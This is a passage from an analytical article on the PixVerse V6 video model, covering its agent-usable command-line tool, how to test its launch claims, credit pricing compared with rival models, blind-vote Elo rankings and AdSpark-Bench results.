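The last option, `--json`, returns the result in a fixed format so that another program can find the video's address. After each command, the tool also returns a number for the outcome, such as 0 for success, 2 for a timeout or 4 if the account has run out of credits. A coding agent can use these numbers to decide whether to try again, change the prompt or ask its user for help.

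PixVerse also publishes instructions that agents such as Claude Code can load. These cover the commands and the limits of each model. The user can then ask in plain words for, for example, a ten-second product video based on a screenshot, and the agent writes the command, waits for the clip and downloads it.

An agent can also waste money by ordering the same clip twice if the connection drops after the first order. To prevent this, PixVerse offers an option to label an order, so that repeating it with the same label doesn't create a second charge. According to PixVerse's public instructions, only paying subscribers can use the tool, and it draws on the same credits as the website.

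By July 2026 the tool also offered V5.6 and several competing models, including Seedance 2.0, Kling 3.0, Veo 3.1 and Sora 2. A subscriber could therefore use a single script to run the same prompts through V6, its predecessor and its main competitors, which is most of what is needed to check the claims in PixVerse's announcement.

### Turning the announcement's claims into tests

PixVerse gave no figures for the improvements it claims in camera work and character performance. Any subscriber could measure both, and generating the test videos would cost little.

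PixVerse's camera claim covers tracking shots, changes of perspective and reveals of the surroundings. Its rate card adds pans, tilts and zooms. To test this, someone could write prompts that each ask for one camera movement, such as a slow pan to the left, and run them all on V5.6 and V6. Raters who don't know which model made each clip would say what the camera did, and each model's score would be the share of clips where their answer matches the prompt. Raters would need to count visible errors separately, because a model can avoid them by hardly moving the camera.

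Suppose that V5.6 got the movement right in 120 of 200 clips and V6 in 140 of 200. The difference would be 10 percentage points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 9 points, just enough to count as evidence of an improvement. With 20 clips from each model, the margin would be about 29 points, and the same difference would be very weak evidence. At PixVerse's prices, 200 silent five-second clips at 720p cost $40 with either model, so the company could have generated all the clips for this test for $80, plus the cost of paying raters.

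The emotion claim is harder to test, because a character whose face never moved would satisfy it. A fair test would include some prompts where the emotion stays the same and others where it has to change at a stated moment, such as when the woman finds that the flask is empty. Raters who hadn't read the prompt would view each shot on its own and name the emotion. A separate check would determine whether she is still recognizably the same woman.

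Testers can check the claim of more realistic physics exactly in simple scenes. A ball dropped from rest falls a distance proportional to the square of the time, so in successive equal intervals it covers distances in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 : 7. The ratio is the same at any picture scale and in slow motion. A tester could ask for a falling ball, seen from the side by a fixed camera, and measure its position frame by frame. Collapsing buildings can't be checked as exactly, but raters could count the clips in which objects pass through each other or change direction for no visible reason.

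PixVerse's most ambitious claim is that one generation can replace separate editing and sound production for a multi-shot advertisement. For the flask advertisement, the clip would need the three requested shots in the right order, the same flask and woman throughout, sounds that fit the action, and the correct spoken words. The useful figure is the share of first attempts that meet every requirement, which can be low even when V6 handles each one well. If clips pass each of five independent checks 90 percent of the time, only 59 percent pass all five.

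The claim about text inside the picture is the easiest to test. A tester can prompt for exact words and count the clips that show them correctly from start to finish. PixVerse says the claim covers English, Chinese and "other languages", but doesn't name the others.

In its Product Hunt launch post, PixVerse claims a 68 percent cut in costs and 57 percent faster production compared with "traditional workflows". It doesn't say what those workflows are, so the figures are hard to check. It also says V6 delivers a 15-second clip "in seconds", but the command-line tool waits up to 300 seconds by default before giving up on a job, which suggests that some jobs take minutes.

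### The limits PixVerse admits

PixVerse's announcement admits weaknesses in directional control and in consistency across large changes of space, both of which fall within areas where it claims improvement. A prompt in which a car turns left while the camera circles it to the right tests both camera accuracy and directional control. Keeping a character's face continuous "through scene changes" often requires consistency across large changes of space. The statements are compatible, since V6 could fail less often than V5.6 and still fail often.

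In its own review of the model, *PixVerse V6 Review in 2026*, PixVerse (2026) warns that complex action, dialogue in several languages and scenes that must show a product accurately still need checking and repeated attempts. The company had promoted V6 in its announcement for action sequences, companies that make videos in several languages, and product advertisements.

For videos with cuts, the review also advises users to repeat a character's description in every shot, for example "the same woman with blonde hair and a blue silk shirt". The flask prompt doesn't follow this advice, because it mentions the red jacket only in shot 3. To follow it, shot 2 would have to describe the hands as those of a woman in a red jacket. This advice suggests that V6 doesn't reliably carry details from one shot to the next unless the prompt repeats them.

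According to the review, a useful benchmark should report the number of retries and the share of clips accepted, but the review reports neither. PixVerse describes the review as a qualitative test, and it is based on three showcased clips.

### What a 15-second clip costs

PixVerse charges by the second, in credits. The table combines the rates on PixVerse's price list with the rate card's price of $0.20 for 45 credits:

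| Quality | Credits per second, silent | Credits per second, with audio | 15 seconds, silent | 15 seconds, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360p | 5 | 7 | $0.33 | $0.47 |
| 540p | 7 | 9 | $0.47 | $0.60 |
| 720p | 9 | 12 | $0.60 | $0.80 |
| 1080p | 18 | 23 | $1.20 | $1.53 |

At 1080p, the silent clip takes 15 × 18 = 270 credits and the clip with audio takes 15 × 23 = 345. With video references in reference-to-video, the clip with audio takes 690 credits, or $3.07.

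These are prices per attempt. If the first clip is unusable and the customer needs three retries, the four attempts cost 1,080 credits ($4.80) without audio or 1,380 credits ($6.13) with it. The customer has then paid for a full minute of video to get 15 usable seconds. More generally, if each attempt has the same chance $p$ of being usable, the average cost of a usable clip is

$$\text{average cost} = \frac{\text{price per attempt}}{p}$$

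An average of four attempts corresponds to $p = 0.25$. PixVerse hasn't published a success rate for V6, so customers can't predict this cost without running their own prompts.

The company's review recommends drafting at a lower quality first. Three drafts at 360p and one final clip at 1080p, all with audio, cost 660 credits, or $2.93. But the final clip may not look like the approved draft, even with the same seed. Most video models start from a grid of random noise, and a larger picture needs a larger grid. If V6 works this way, the result will probably differ. The command-line tool can instead enlarge an existing clip to 1080p, which keeps the approved version.

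### Why the published prices differ

Three prices per minute are in circulation for V6 at 1080p: $4.80, $5.40 and $6.90. The first appears in the Product Hunt post. The other two follow from Cloudflare's rates of $0.09 a second without audio and $0.115 with it. All three are consistent with the same credit rates. They differ in whether they include sound and in how many credits a dollar buys:

| Credits per dollar | Where this rate appears | One minute, silent | One minute, with audio |
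|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | Rate card | $4.80 | $6.13 |
| 200 | Heading of the price list; Cloudflare's prices | $5.40 | $6.90 |
| 178 | Largest API membership ($6,000) | $6.06 | $7.74 |
| 150 | Smallest API membership ($100) | $7.20 | $9.20 |
| 100 | Credit packs | $10.80 | $13.80 |

The price list begins with "$1 = 200 Credits", but no pack or membership on it offers that rate. A $10 pack, for example, contains 1,000 credits. An earlier version of the list begins with "$1 = 100 Credits", which matches the packs, so PixVerse may have updated the heading without changing the pack prices. Magic Hour's *PixVerse pricing* finds 225 credits to the dollar on PixVerse's current developer page, so $6.13 is probably the best estimate of the current price with audio.

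Website subscriptions are priced differently. On 3 December 2026, GenCost's *PixVerse Pricing (December 2026)* (2026) listed four monthly plans: $10 for 1,200 credits, $30 for 6,000, $60 for 15,000 and $249 for 30,000. The $249 plan charges about twice as much per credit as the $60 plan, and presumably includes other benefits. Magic Hour warns against using these plans to calculate API prices. The warning matters for coding agents because the command-line tool uses subscription credits.

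The Product Hunt post lists V6 at $4.80 a minute, compared with $13.44 for Kling 3.0, $18.00 for Sora 2 Pro and $24.00 for Veo 3.1. The V6 price is for video without sound. The Veo 3.1 price works out to $0.40 a second, the same rate a developer quotes from Google's documentation in a forum post, *The documentation for Veo 3.1 using table is incostient*. That rate almost certainly includes audio, because Veo 3.1 generates sound by default. The comparison makes Veo 3.1 look five times as expensive as V6, but it is about 3.9 times as expensive when both include sound, assuming the same price per credit. The Product Hunt post credits its figures to Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, so the mismatch may not have started with PixVerse.

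V6 is still much cheaper than Veo 3.1 after that correction. The company's rate card, which gives separate prices with and without audio for some models, has a better comparison. For image-to-video at 720p, it lists V6 with audio at $0.053 a second, Kling 3.0 with audio at $0.116, Sora 2 at $0.10 and Veo 3.1 Fast at $0.15. Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 Fast are cheaper versions that the launch post left out.

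Even this table slightly favors V6 over its predecessor, V5.6, because it converts their credits to dollars at different rates. It lists V5.6 with audio at $0.08 a second, which matches the $0.40 for five seconds in Cloudflare's *Pixverse v5.6*. That price assumes 200 credits to the dollar, while V6's assumes 225. At 225, V5.6 with audio would cost $0.071 a second.

### Length and price compared with other models

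Credits give a cleaner comparison with V5.6, because they leave out the changing price of a credit:

| Clip | V5.6, silent | V6, silent | V5.6, with audio | V6, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 720p, 5 seconds | 45 | 45 | 80 | 60 |
| 720p, 10 seconds | 99 | 90 | 144 | 120 |
| 1080p, 5 seconds | 75 | 90 | 150 | 115 |
| 1080p, 8 seconds | 150 | 144 | 195 | 184 |

In these examples, V6 costs 6 to 25 percent less than V5.6 for clips with audio, but 20 percent more for a silent five-second clip at 1080p. The longest 1080p clip on the V5.6 price list is 8 seconds, so V6 nearly doubles the maximum length at that resolution.

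The price of multi-shot video fell more. V5.5 charged 30 extra credits for it, so an 8-second 1080p clip with several shots and audio cost 280 credits. The price list shows no such surcharge for V6, so the same clip costs 184 credits, about a third less. Because V6 is priced by the second, a user can also test a movement that might not work in a three-second clip for a fifth of the price of the full 15 seconds.

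By late 2026, however, 15 seconds was no longer especially long. Alibaba's Wan 3.0 generates up to 30 seconds at 1080p for $6 and accepts PDFs and PowerPoint slides as input, according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's Wan3.0 generates AI videos up to 30 seconds long* (2026). Sand.ai's MAGI-2 matches that length at a list price of 0.5 yuan a second at 1080p, according to ifanr's *Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的 MAGI-2* (2026). At that price, a 30-second clip costs 15 yuan, or about $2.10. MAGI-2 takes prompts of up to 20,000 characters.

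| Model | Longest clip | Price of 30 seconds at 1080p |
|---|---|---|
| PixVerse V6, with audio | 15 seconds | $3.07, as two clips |
| Wan 3.0 | 30 seconds | $6.00 |
| MAGI-2 | 30 seconds | About $2.10 |

V6 costs about half as much as Wan 3.0 for a video of the same length, but MAGI-2 is cheaper than both. Sand.ai also plans to release MAGI-2's weights, which would let companies with enough computing power run the model themselves.

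V6 users also have to join two clips to reach 30 seconds. Extension continues an existing clip but doesn't offer the multi-shot switch. For a 30-second advertisement with cuts throughout, the user would have to make a second multi-shot clip separately, perhaps starting from the last frame of the first. V6 would then generate the second clip from only that frame and the prompt. The woman's face and the flask could both change if the frame showed only the valley.

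## What blind preference votes show

Artificial Analysis, the company PixVerse credits for its price comparison, runs blind comparisons of dozens of video models. Raters choose which of two clips they prefer, but they don't judge whether a camera movement was right or a face stayed the same. They have compared V6 with other models thousands of times, and PixVerse bases its boldest advertising claims on the results.

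### How Artificial Analysis collects votes

Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes the procedure as of December 2026. An evaluator sees two unlabeled clips that different models made from the same prompt, and can switch between them in a single player. Voting opens only after each clip has played for at least eight seconds. For clips with sound, the company asks evaluators to use headphones and judge the audio too. It also evens out the loudness so that no clip can win by being louder.

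The clips are widescreen, up to 1080p and 10 seconds long, so nobody votes on V6 at its full 15 seconds.

Artificial Analysis bases its rankings on votes from evaluators it has screened. Anyone can vote on its website, but those votes no longer count. About one in five comparisons in a session is a check with an obvious answer, and if an evaluator fails these checks, the company discards the whole session. Without this filtering, random clicks would make models look more alike than they are, though on average they wouldn't change which one is ahead. For example, if attentive viewers prefer one model 66 percent of the time but a fifth of all votes are random clicks, the recorded share is 0.8 × 66 + 0.2 × 50, or about 63 percent.

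Artificial Analysis ranks silent video and video with audio separately, for both text-to-video and image-to-video. It never pairs a silent clip with one that has sound.

V6's known scores come from earlier versions of these rankings, and some rules have changed since. In June and August the company attributed its results to "blind user votes", but by October it attributed them to its "validated private evaluators".

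### From votes to Elo ratings

An Elo rating is a score computed from pairwise votes, in which the gap between two models predicts how often one is preferred. If the first model's score is $d$ points higher than the second's, the expected share of votes for the first is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, 35 points give 55 percent, 100 points give 64 percent and 200 points give 76 percent.

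In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* had V6 at 1066 and V5.6 at 947, a gap of 119 points:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-119/400}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.504} \approx 0.66$$

Viewers should therefore prefer V6 to its predecessor about 66 percent of the time. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 shared the lead at 1211, which puts V6 145 points behind:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{145/400}} = \frac{1}{1 + 2.304} \approx 0.30$$

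Viewers can be expected to choose V6's clip in about 30 percent of blind comparisons with Seedance 2.0.

The original Elo system, designed for chess, adjusts both players' scores after each game, so the result depends on the order of the games and on how large an adjustment the organizer allows. According to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), rankings made this way depended heavily on such settings. The researchers found that the Bradley-Terry method, which has no settings to choose, could be the best option for large datasets in which every model has a similar number of comparisons.

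Artificial Analysis uses Bradley-Terry and reports the results on the Elo scale. It fits all the votes at once, looking for the set of scores that makes the actual votes most probable. In symbols, it maximizes

$$\sum_{\text{votes}} \log \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_{\text{winner}} - R_{\text{loser}})/400}}$$

where $R$ is a model's score. With only two models, the answer is simple. If one wins a share $p$ of the votes, the gap is $400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$, so 66 wins in 100 give a gap of 115 points.

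The method assumes that one number can describe each model's strength, so multiplying the odds of A over B by the odds of B over C gives the odds of A over C. The June scores imply odds of about 2 to 1 for V6 over V5.6 and 2.3 to 1 for Seedance 2.0 over V6. Seedance 2.0 should then beat V5.6 by about 4.6 to 1, or 82 percent of the time, even if few evaluators saw those two side by side. The assumption fails if, for example, one model wins mainly on faces and another mainly on action, and the prompts differ from one pair of models to the next.

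Only the gaps between scores affect the predictions, so adding 500 points to every model would leave all the percentages the same. Artificial Analysis therefore has to set the scale by fixing one model, the anchor, at exactly 1000. The anchor was Seedance 1.5 pro in June and Kling 3.0 Pro by October, so readers can't tell from a score of 1066 in one ranking and 1024 in another whether a model got better or worse.

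Each score also has a 95 percent confidence interval, a range meant to contain the model's true score in 95 of 100 repetitions of the voting and scoring. V6's June score was 1066 ± 9, based on 6,631 samples. If each sample is one vote and the votes split about evenly, V6's share of wins is uncertain by 1.2 percentage points, or 8 Elo points, which is close to the published margin. Artificial Analysis warns that its intervals may be slightly too narrow because it treats votes by the same person or on the same prompt as independent.

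### V6's results from April to October

The silent scores below come from copies of Artificial Analysis' data dated 6 April in Magic Hour's *Image to Video Model Leaderboard* (2026) and *Text to Video Model Leaderboard* (2026). The August figures are from Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, and the October figures are from its *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*.

| 2026 | Ranking | V6's place | V6 | V5.6 | Seedance 2.0 | Anchor |
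|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | Image-to-video, silent | 2nd | 1339 | 1291 | 1356 | Not given |
| 6 April | Text-to-video, silent | 4th | 1240 | 1228 | 1274 | Not given |
| June | Text-to-video, with audio | 14th of 23 | 1066 ± 9 | 947 | 1211 | Seedance 1.5 pro |
| August | Image-to-video, with audio | 16th of 31 | 1065 ± 7 | 957 | 1191 | Seedance 1.5 pro |
| October | Image-to-video, with audio | 14th of 23 | 1024 ± 17 | Not listed | 1121 | Kling 3.0 Pro |

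V6's score fell by 41 points between August and October, but this was because the anchor changed. In August, Kling 3.0 Pro scored 1072, seven points more than V6. Subtracting 72 from every August score puts Kling at 1000 and V6 at 993. On that scale, V6 gained 31 points by October and moved slightly ahead of Kling. Its expected share of votes against Kling rose from 49 to 53 percent.

V6's score was based on 9,734 samples in August but only 3,451 in October, so Artificial Analysis evidently stopped counting many of the older votes. The smaller sample alone would widen the margin of error from 7 points to about 12. The rest of the increase to 17 probably comes from a newer method that includes the uncertainty in every other model's score.

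Ranks are less stable than scores. In another copy of the August ranking, V6 had 24 more samples and one more point, which moved it from 16th to 15th. Artificial Analysis gave V6's plausible range of ranks as 13th to 18th in the first copy and 12th to 17th in the second.

Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 2.1 of its rankings, which is again anchored on Kling 3.0 Pro and drops a few models. V6's place in the new version is unclear. Sand.ai's MAGI-2 had taken first place in image-to-video by late November, according to 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026).

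### Where "No.2 globally" and "ELO 1,343" come from

In its introduction to V6, PixVerse describes the model as "ranked No.2 globally", alongside Seedance 2.0, but doesn't say which ranking it means or give a date. The claim matches the silent image-to-video ranking of early April, where Seedance 2.0 was first and V6 second. V6 was fourth in silent text-to-video, behind Seedance 2.0, SkyReels V4 and Kling 3.0 Pro.

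V6 only narrowly placed second, even in image-to-video. It led xAI's grok-imagine-video by six points, so it would be expected to win 51 percent of votes between the two. Magic Hour's copy of the ranking has no confidence intervals, but a six-point gap would be within the margin of error in every later ranking that included V6. By August, V6 had dropped out of the top five, and the fifth-placed model had a score of 1325.

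The Product Hunt post gives the more precise figure, "ELO 1,343", which it credits to Artificial Analysis on 2 April 2026. This almost certainly comes from the same silent image-to-video ranking, where V6 scored 1,339 four days later. A four-point difference is normal while votes for a new model are still coming in. V6's text-to-video score was about 100 points lower.

The post also calls V6 the "highest ranked model in the comparison". It names only three rivals: Kling 3.0, Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro. V6 did score higher than the first two. On 6 April, the best version of Kling 3.0 had 1298 and Veo 3.1 had 1247. Magic Hour lists no Artificial Analysis score for Sora 2 Pro in image-to-video. The comparison leaves out Seedance 2.0, which was ahead of V6. PixVerse also put the score in a post that promotes "15-second 1080P audiovisual video", although voters in that ranking heard no sound.

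PixVerse had made a similar claim about V5.6, announcing that it ranked second in both text-to-video and image-to-video. Blockchain.News' *PixVerse V5.6 Achieves #2 Global Rank on Artificial Analysis Video Generation Leaderboard* (2026) dates the company's post to 28 February. By 6 April, V5.6 was seventh in the silent text-to-video ranking and eighth in the silent image-to-video ranking. Three of the six models above it in text-to-video, including V6, had come out in March.

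PixVerse also described these blind tests as covering "visual quality, temporal coherence, physical accuracy, and cost-efficiency". Voters may consider the first three when they choose a clip, but Artificial Analysis doesn't score them separately in its overall ranking. The Elo rating doesn't take cost into account.

Arena, a different voting site, ranked V5.6 much lower at about the same time. On 6 March, its text-to-video ranking included only one PixVerse model, in 15th place of 37 with a score of 1228 ± 14 (Arena, 2026). Magic Hour's copy of the ranking identifies the model as V5.6. Sora 2 Pro, by contrast, ranked higher on Arena (fourth) than in Artificial Analysis' silent ranking (19th). One possible reason for these differences is that Arena's voters hear the clips.

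In April, neither Arena nor a third site, Design Arena, had a score for V6. On 12 May, Arena still listed only one PixVerse model, probably still V5.6, and now ranked it 17th of 39. Magic Hour's "consensus" ranking places V6 third in both categories, but its only source for V6 is Artificial Analysis.

Arena's rankings change quickly too. A ByteDance model led in May, but by mid-November Seedance 2.0 was sixth and its successor, Seedance 2.5, was seventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

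### Why V6 placed lower with sound

V6 fell from fourth place in the silent text-to-video ranking in April to 14th in the ranking with audio in June. The models in the middle of the June ranking were very close together, so the drop is less severe than it looks. Only 33 points separated V6 from third place, which means viewers should prefer V6 to the third-placed model 45 percent of the time. The 13 entries above V6 also came from only seven developers and included four versions of Kling 3.0 and three of Veo 3.1.

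Newer rivals explain very little of the June result. Of the 13 models ranked above V6, only Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 came out after March, and nine of the others had been behind V6 in the silent ranking. Newer rivals matter much more in October's image-to-video ranking, where 11 of the 13 models above V6 came out after March. The other two were Seedance 2.0 and Veo 3.1, and Veo led V6 by only four points.

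Comparing V6 with the same rivals in both text-to-video rankings takes new models out of the question. These are the shares of votes that the Elo scores predict for V6:

| V6 against | Silent, 6 April | With audio, June |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 45% | 30% |
| Kling 3.0 Pro | 50% | 46% |
| Veo 3.1 | 54% | 46% |
| Sora 2 (December version) | 59% | 48% |
| Seedance 1.5 pro | 59% | 59% |
| PixVerse V5.6 | 52% | 66% |

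V6 does worse against the first four with sound than without, which suggests that its audio is weaker than theirs, but most of its apparent loss to Kling 3.0 Pro probably has nothing to do with audio. The April scores came from at most a week of voting, and V6's was probably a little too high. By June, V6 had dropped out of the silent top five, where fifth place scored 1232, so it had presumably lost at least eight points. Kling had meanwhile risen to 1250, which put V6 at least 18 points behind it without sound, compared with 27 points behind with sound.

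Like V6, Kling 3.0 Pro has a large drop against Seedance 2.0, with its expected share falling from 45 percent to 34. Seedance 2.0 seems to gain an unusual amount from its sound, which makes every rival look worse by comparison.

V5.6 and V6 were almost level in silent text-to-video, but V5.6 was 119 points behind with audio. August's image-to-video ranking has a similar gap of 108 points, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. V5.6 probably had poor sound, and V6 fixed much of the problem.

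The blind votes give only weak support to PixVerse's launch claims of better camera work and character performance, which viewers can see without sound. In the silent rankings, V6's expected share of votes against V5.6 was 52 percent for text-to-video, which could easily be chance, and 57 percent for image-to-video. The votes are much stronger evidence of an improvement in clips with sound.

"Sound" may also cover more than the audio track. Artificial Analysis now writes its prompts for these rankings to include dialogue, effects and music where they suit the scene. If it already did so in June, V6 had to show more people talking, and voters could have marked it down for unnatural mouths and faces as well as voices.

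Different voters could account for some of the change. In October, Artificial Analysis said its silent image-to-video scores still included public votes from before 1 January 2026, while its scores with audio came only from its private evaluators' votes. V6 didn't exist before that date, so those public votes could affect its score only indirectly, through older models. The rules in April may have been looser. Random clicking would have narrowed the gaps between models without changing their order, so different voters could explain the changes in order only if they also had different tastes.

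V6's June rankings probably have three causes: its early score for silent video was slightly too high, its sound was somewhat weaker than that of Veo 3.1 and Sora 2, and the models' scores were so close that small differences shifted its rank by many places.

### What the votes leave out

A high Elo rating doesn't show that a model followed a multi-shot prompt. A voter comparing versions of the flask advertisement might prefer one beautiful shot of the tent to three clumsy shots in the right order. Artificial Analysis's list of default settings doesn't mention V6's multi-shot switch, so voters may never have seen V6 attempt a cut.

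Multi-shot ability also has little weight in an overall score. Under the current rules, Artificial Analysis spreads text-to-video comparisons evenly over ten capabilities, one of which is "Multi-Scene & Narrative". A model that lost every one of those comparisons and won half of all the others would still win 45 percent overall. That would lower its score by only 35 points, about the distance between third and 14th place in June.

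Votes also don't show how often a model makes an unusable clip. Suppose one model always makes a decent clip, while another makes a superb clip 70 percent of the time and a useless one the other 30 percent. The second model would win 70 percent of the votes and lead by 147 points, but its users would have to throw away three clips in ten. When both clips are unusable, a voter still picks one, and that vote counts as a normal win.

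In video editing, Artificial Analysis rates a model only on the prompts it completed, so prompts it refuses don't count. The Chinese SuperCLUE benchmark instead gave V6 and some other models zero for tasks they couldn't complete, according to 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026).

The votes don't record why evaluators preferred a clip. V6 could have beaten V5.6 because of its voices, its colors or its faces, and the overall score would be the same. Artificial Analysis' newer category rankings help narrow down the reason. They include camera control, human anatomy (which covers facial expressions), text in the picture, physics, and dialogue with lip sync, so they match most of PixVerse's launch claims. Scores for both V6 and V5.6 in these categories would be far more informative than second place overall. Evaluators see short hints about what each prompt is meant to test, but they still choose the clip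 they prefer, so a model can win a camera-control comparison because of better lighting.

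## What academic benchmarks measured

Two academic benchmarks tested V6 on fixed sets of tasks. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AdSpark*, had 19 models make product advertisements, one of the uses for which PixVerse promotes V6. Jia, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *RAVEN-Eval*, compared 20 models on prompts about movement, materials and crowded scenes. Both benchmarks depend heavily on model judges, AI models that compare or score the clips in place of human raters. They cover different parts of PixVerse's announcement:

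| Launch claim | AdSpark-Bench | RAVEN-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Several shots from one prompt | Yes, in 175 cases | No |
| Native audio | Yes | No, all clips are silent |
| More accurate camera movement | Yes, shot by shot | Barely, since many prompts ask for a fixed camera |
| Steadier emotion, faces and body language | No | No |
| More realistic collisions and action | Only the smoothness of motion | Yes |
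| Accurate text in the picture | Only text on packaging | Only as part of some tasks |

Neither benchmark includes V5.6, the model V6 replaced. Yang and colleagues tested V5 and Jia and colleagues tested V5.5, so some of the gains they found may predate V6.

### How AdSpark-Bench checks a multi-shot plan

Researchers at Peking University and the Chinese online retailer JD.com published AdSpark-Bench in October 2026. It has 220 test cases, each for a different type of product. The model receives a photo of the product and a prompt describing the scene, the style, the selling points and the narration. The prompt also gives each shot's start and end times, its type (such as a close-up of a detail) and its camera movement. Of the 220 cases, 45 have one shot, 131 have two and 44 have three.

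A program called TransNetV2 first finds the cuts in the finished clip, without access to the plan. The benchmark then matches each generated shot to the planned shot whose time interval it overlaps best:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{time the two shots share}}{\text{time covered by either shot}}$$

Suppose the plan for the flask advertisement has three five-second shots, but the model makes only two, with a cut at six seconds. The first generated shot and the planned shot of the tent share five seconds and together cover six, so their overlap is 0.83. The second generated shot runs from 6 to 15 seconds. Its overlap is 0.40 with the planned pouring shot and 0.56 with the planned shot of the woman drinking, so the benchmark matches it to the drinking shot and leaves the pouring shot without a match.

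The score for shot structure combines the number of shots with the timing of the cuts:

$$S = 0.4\left(1 - \frac{|N_{\text{made}} - N_{\text{planned}}|}{N_{\text{planned}}}\right) + 0.6\,B$$

$N$ is the number of shots and $B$ is the share of planned cuts that have a real cut within half a second. In the example, the planned cuts are at 5 and 10 seconds, and the only real cut is a second late. $B$ is therefore 0, and the score is 0.4 × 2/3, or 0.27. If the real cut were at 5.3 seconds, $B$ would be 0.5 and the score would be 0.57.

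### V6 often failed to cut

These are the scores, out of 100, that depend on cuts. The last column leaves out LTX-AdSpark, a model Yang and colleagues trained on their own collection of advertisements.

| Measure | V5 | V6 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and timing of shots | 35.5 | 50.8 | 89.4 (HappyHorse-1.1) |
| Product stays the same across cuts | 2.8 | 55.2 | 95.0 (Seedance 2.0) |
| Natural transitions | 2.1 | 54.6 | 90.1 (Seedance 2.0) |
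| No glitches around cuts | 2.3 | 59.4 | 95.4 (HappyHorse-1.1) |
| Coherent story | 2.5 | 55.8 | 91.5 (Seedance 2.0) |

V6's 55.2 for product consistency is more likely due to many of its clips having no cuts than to the product changing badly at many cuts. When a case calls for several shots and the program detects only one, the benchmark gives it zero for consistency across cuts. The near-zero scores of V5 and other models that rarely cut suggest that the same rule applies to the last four rows of the table.

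The glitch score can be used to estimate how often V6 cut. It averages 59.43 over the 175 multi-shot cases, equivalent to 104 perfect scores and 71 zeros. No case can score above 100, so V6 must have cut in at least 104 cases, or 59 percent. The true share is probably close to that. If V6 cut in exactly 104 cases, those clips averaged 93 for product consistency, 92 for transitions and 94 for story, about as high as Seedance 2.0's scores. If it cut in many more, the quality of those clips would have to be much lower than other models achieve when they cut.

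V6's timing was worse. A model that never cuts gets 35.0 for shot structure, because one-shot cases need no cuts and the number of shots earns partial credit. V5 scored barely above that. If V6 made the right number of shots in all 104 clips, its score of 50.8 would mean that only about 20 had their cuts where the plan put them. If it sometimes added extra shots, more of its cuts could have been on time. V6 had only the times in the prompt to work from.

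The multi-shot switch could explain much of this. Yang and colleagues used each model's official settings, but it is unclear whether V6's switch was on. If it was on, about 40 percent of attempts at a multi-shot advertisement fail before anyone checks the flask or the woman's face. If it was off, the result shows how V6 responds to a written request for cuts, and customers may do better with the switch on.

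In either case, V6 is far ahead of V5 at making multi-shot video, though V5.5 probably deserves part of the credit.

### Products, camera and sound

The other measures give a mixed picture of V6:

| Measure | V5 | V6 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product matches the photo | 61.8 | 58.8 | 71.6 (MV-S2V) |
| Text on the packaging | 18.5 | 22.9 | 34.3 (Seedance 2.0) |
| Shot type and camera movement | 67.2 | 62.4 | 67.2 (V5) |
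| Scene, style and selling points | 76.9 | 83.2 | 85.2 (Seedance 2.0) |
| Motion within a shot | 57.9 | 55.2 | 59.1 (VINO) |
| Background sound | None | 49.8 | 52.4 (HappyHorse-1.1) |
| Narration matches the script | None | 70.1 | 83.6 (HappyHorse-1.1) |
| Attractiveness to a customer | 61.1 | 65.5 | 65.5 (V6) |
| Creative quality | 53.1 | 58.4 | 59.0 (HappyHorse-1.1) |
| Beauty of single frames | 42.1 | 32.5 | 43.4 (MV-S2V) |
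| Technical quality of single frames | 74.5 | 67.7 | 75.3 (SkyReels-V3) |

The camera score is directly relevant to PixVerse's camera claim. GPT-5.5 uses frames and motion measurements from each shot to judge whether the shot type and camera movement match the plan. V6 scored almost five points below V5. The comparison is somewhat unfair to V6, because the benchmark averages only over shots it can match to the plan. V5 usually made a single shot and wasn't penalized for leaving out the others, while any extra shot from V6 scored zero. But Kling 3.0 Omni cut between shots in at least 94 percent of the multi-shot cases and still scored 66.4, so the result is weak evidence against PixVerse's claim.

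The score for matching the product photo has a similar problem. The benchmark isolates the product in 16 frames and compares its appearance with the photo. Open models such as MV-S2V and VACE scored highest, but they almost never cut between shots, which makes it easier to keep the product consistent. V5 may also have started its clips from the photo, since Yang and colleagues credit V6 with more flexible use of reference images. V6's score of 58.8 is ordinary among models that often cut. Seedance 2.0 scored 63.0, HappyHorse-1.1 60.0 and Kling 57.6.

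Every model had trouble with text on packaging. The benchmark tests this on 72 products with clear lettering. Software reads each product's label, and the benchmark counts how many characters would need to change to match the correct text. V6 did slightly better than V5 but much worse than Seedance 2.0. The test involves copying small print from a photo, which is probably harder than producing the text PixVerse advertises, such as a slogan requested in the prompt.

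V6's narration scored lowest of the seven models that produced sound, while Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 Omni both scored about 80. A speech recognition program transcribes each clip, and the benchmark compares the transcript with the script character by character. A score of 70 is like getting three of every ten characters wrong. Some of the errors come from the speech recognition, but that affects every model. V6's low score fits the blind votes, in which it did worse against several rivals once voters could hear the clips. The background sound scores do little to distinguish the models, because all seven fell between 49 and 53.

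The two measures of visual appeal put V6 at opposite ends of the 19 models. It came first for attractiveness, which GPT-5.5 judged in the role of a potential customer, and last for the beauty of its individual frames, which a separate image-scoring program rated. The attractiveness score deserves more trust because Yang and colleagues checked it against human raters and report no such check for the program. However, V6 only narrowly beat LTX-AdSpark, which scored 65.1, and HappyHorse-1.1, which scored 64.9, and the paper gives no margins of error. If scores for single clips typically vary by 15 points, a 220-clip average is uncertain by about one point, which is more than V6's lead.

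### How RAVEN-Eval turns judgments into scores

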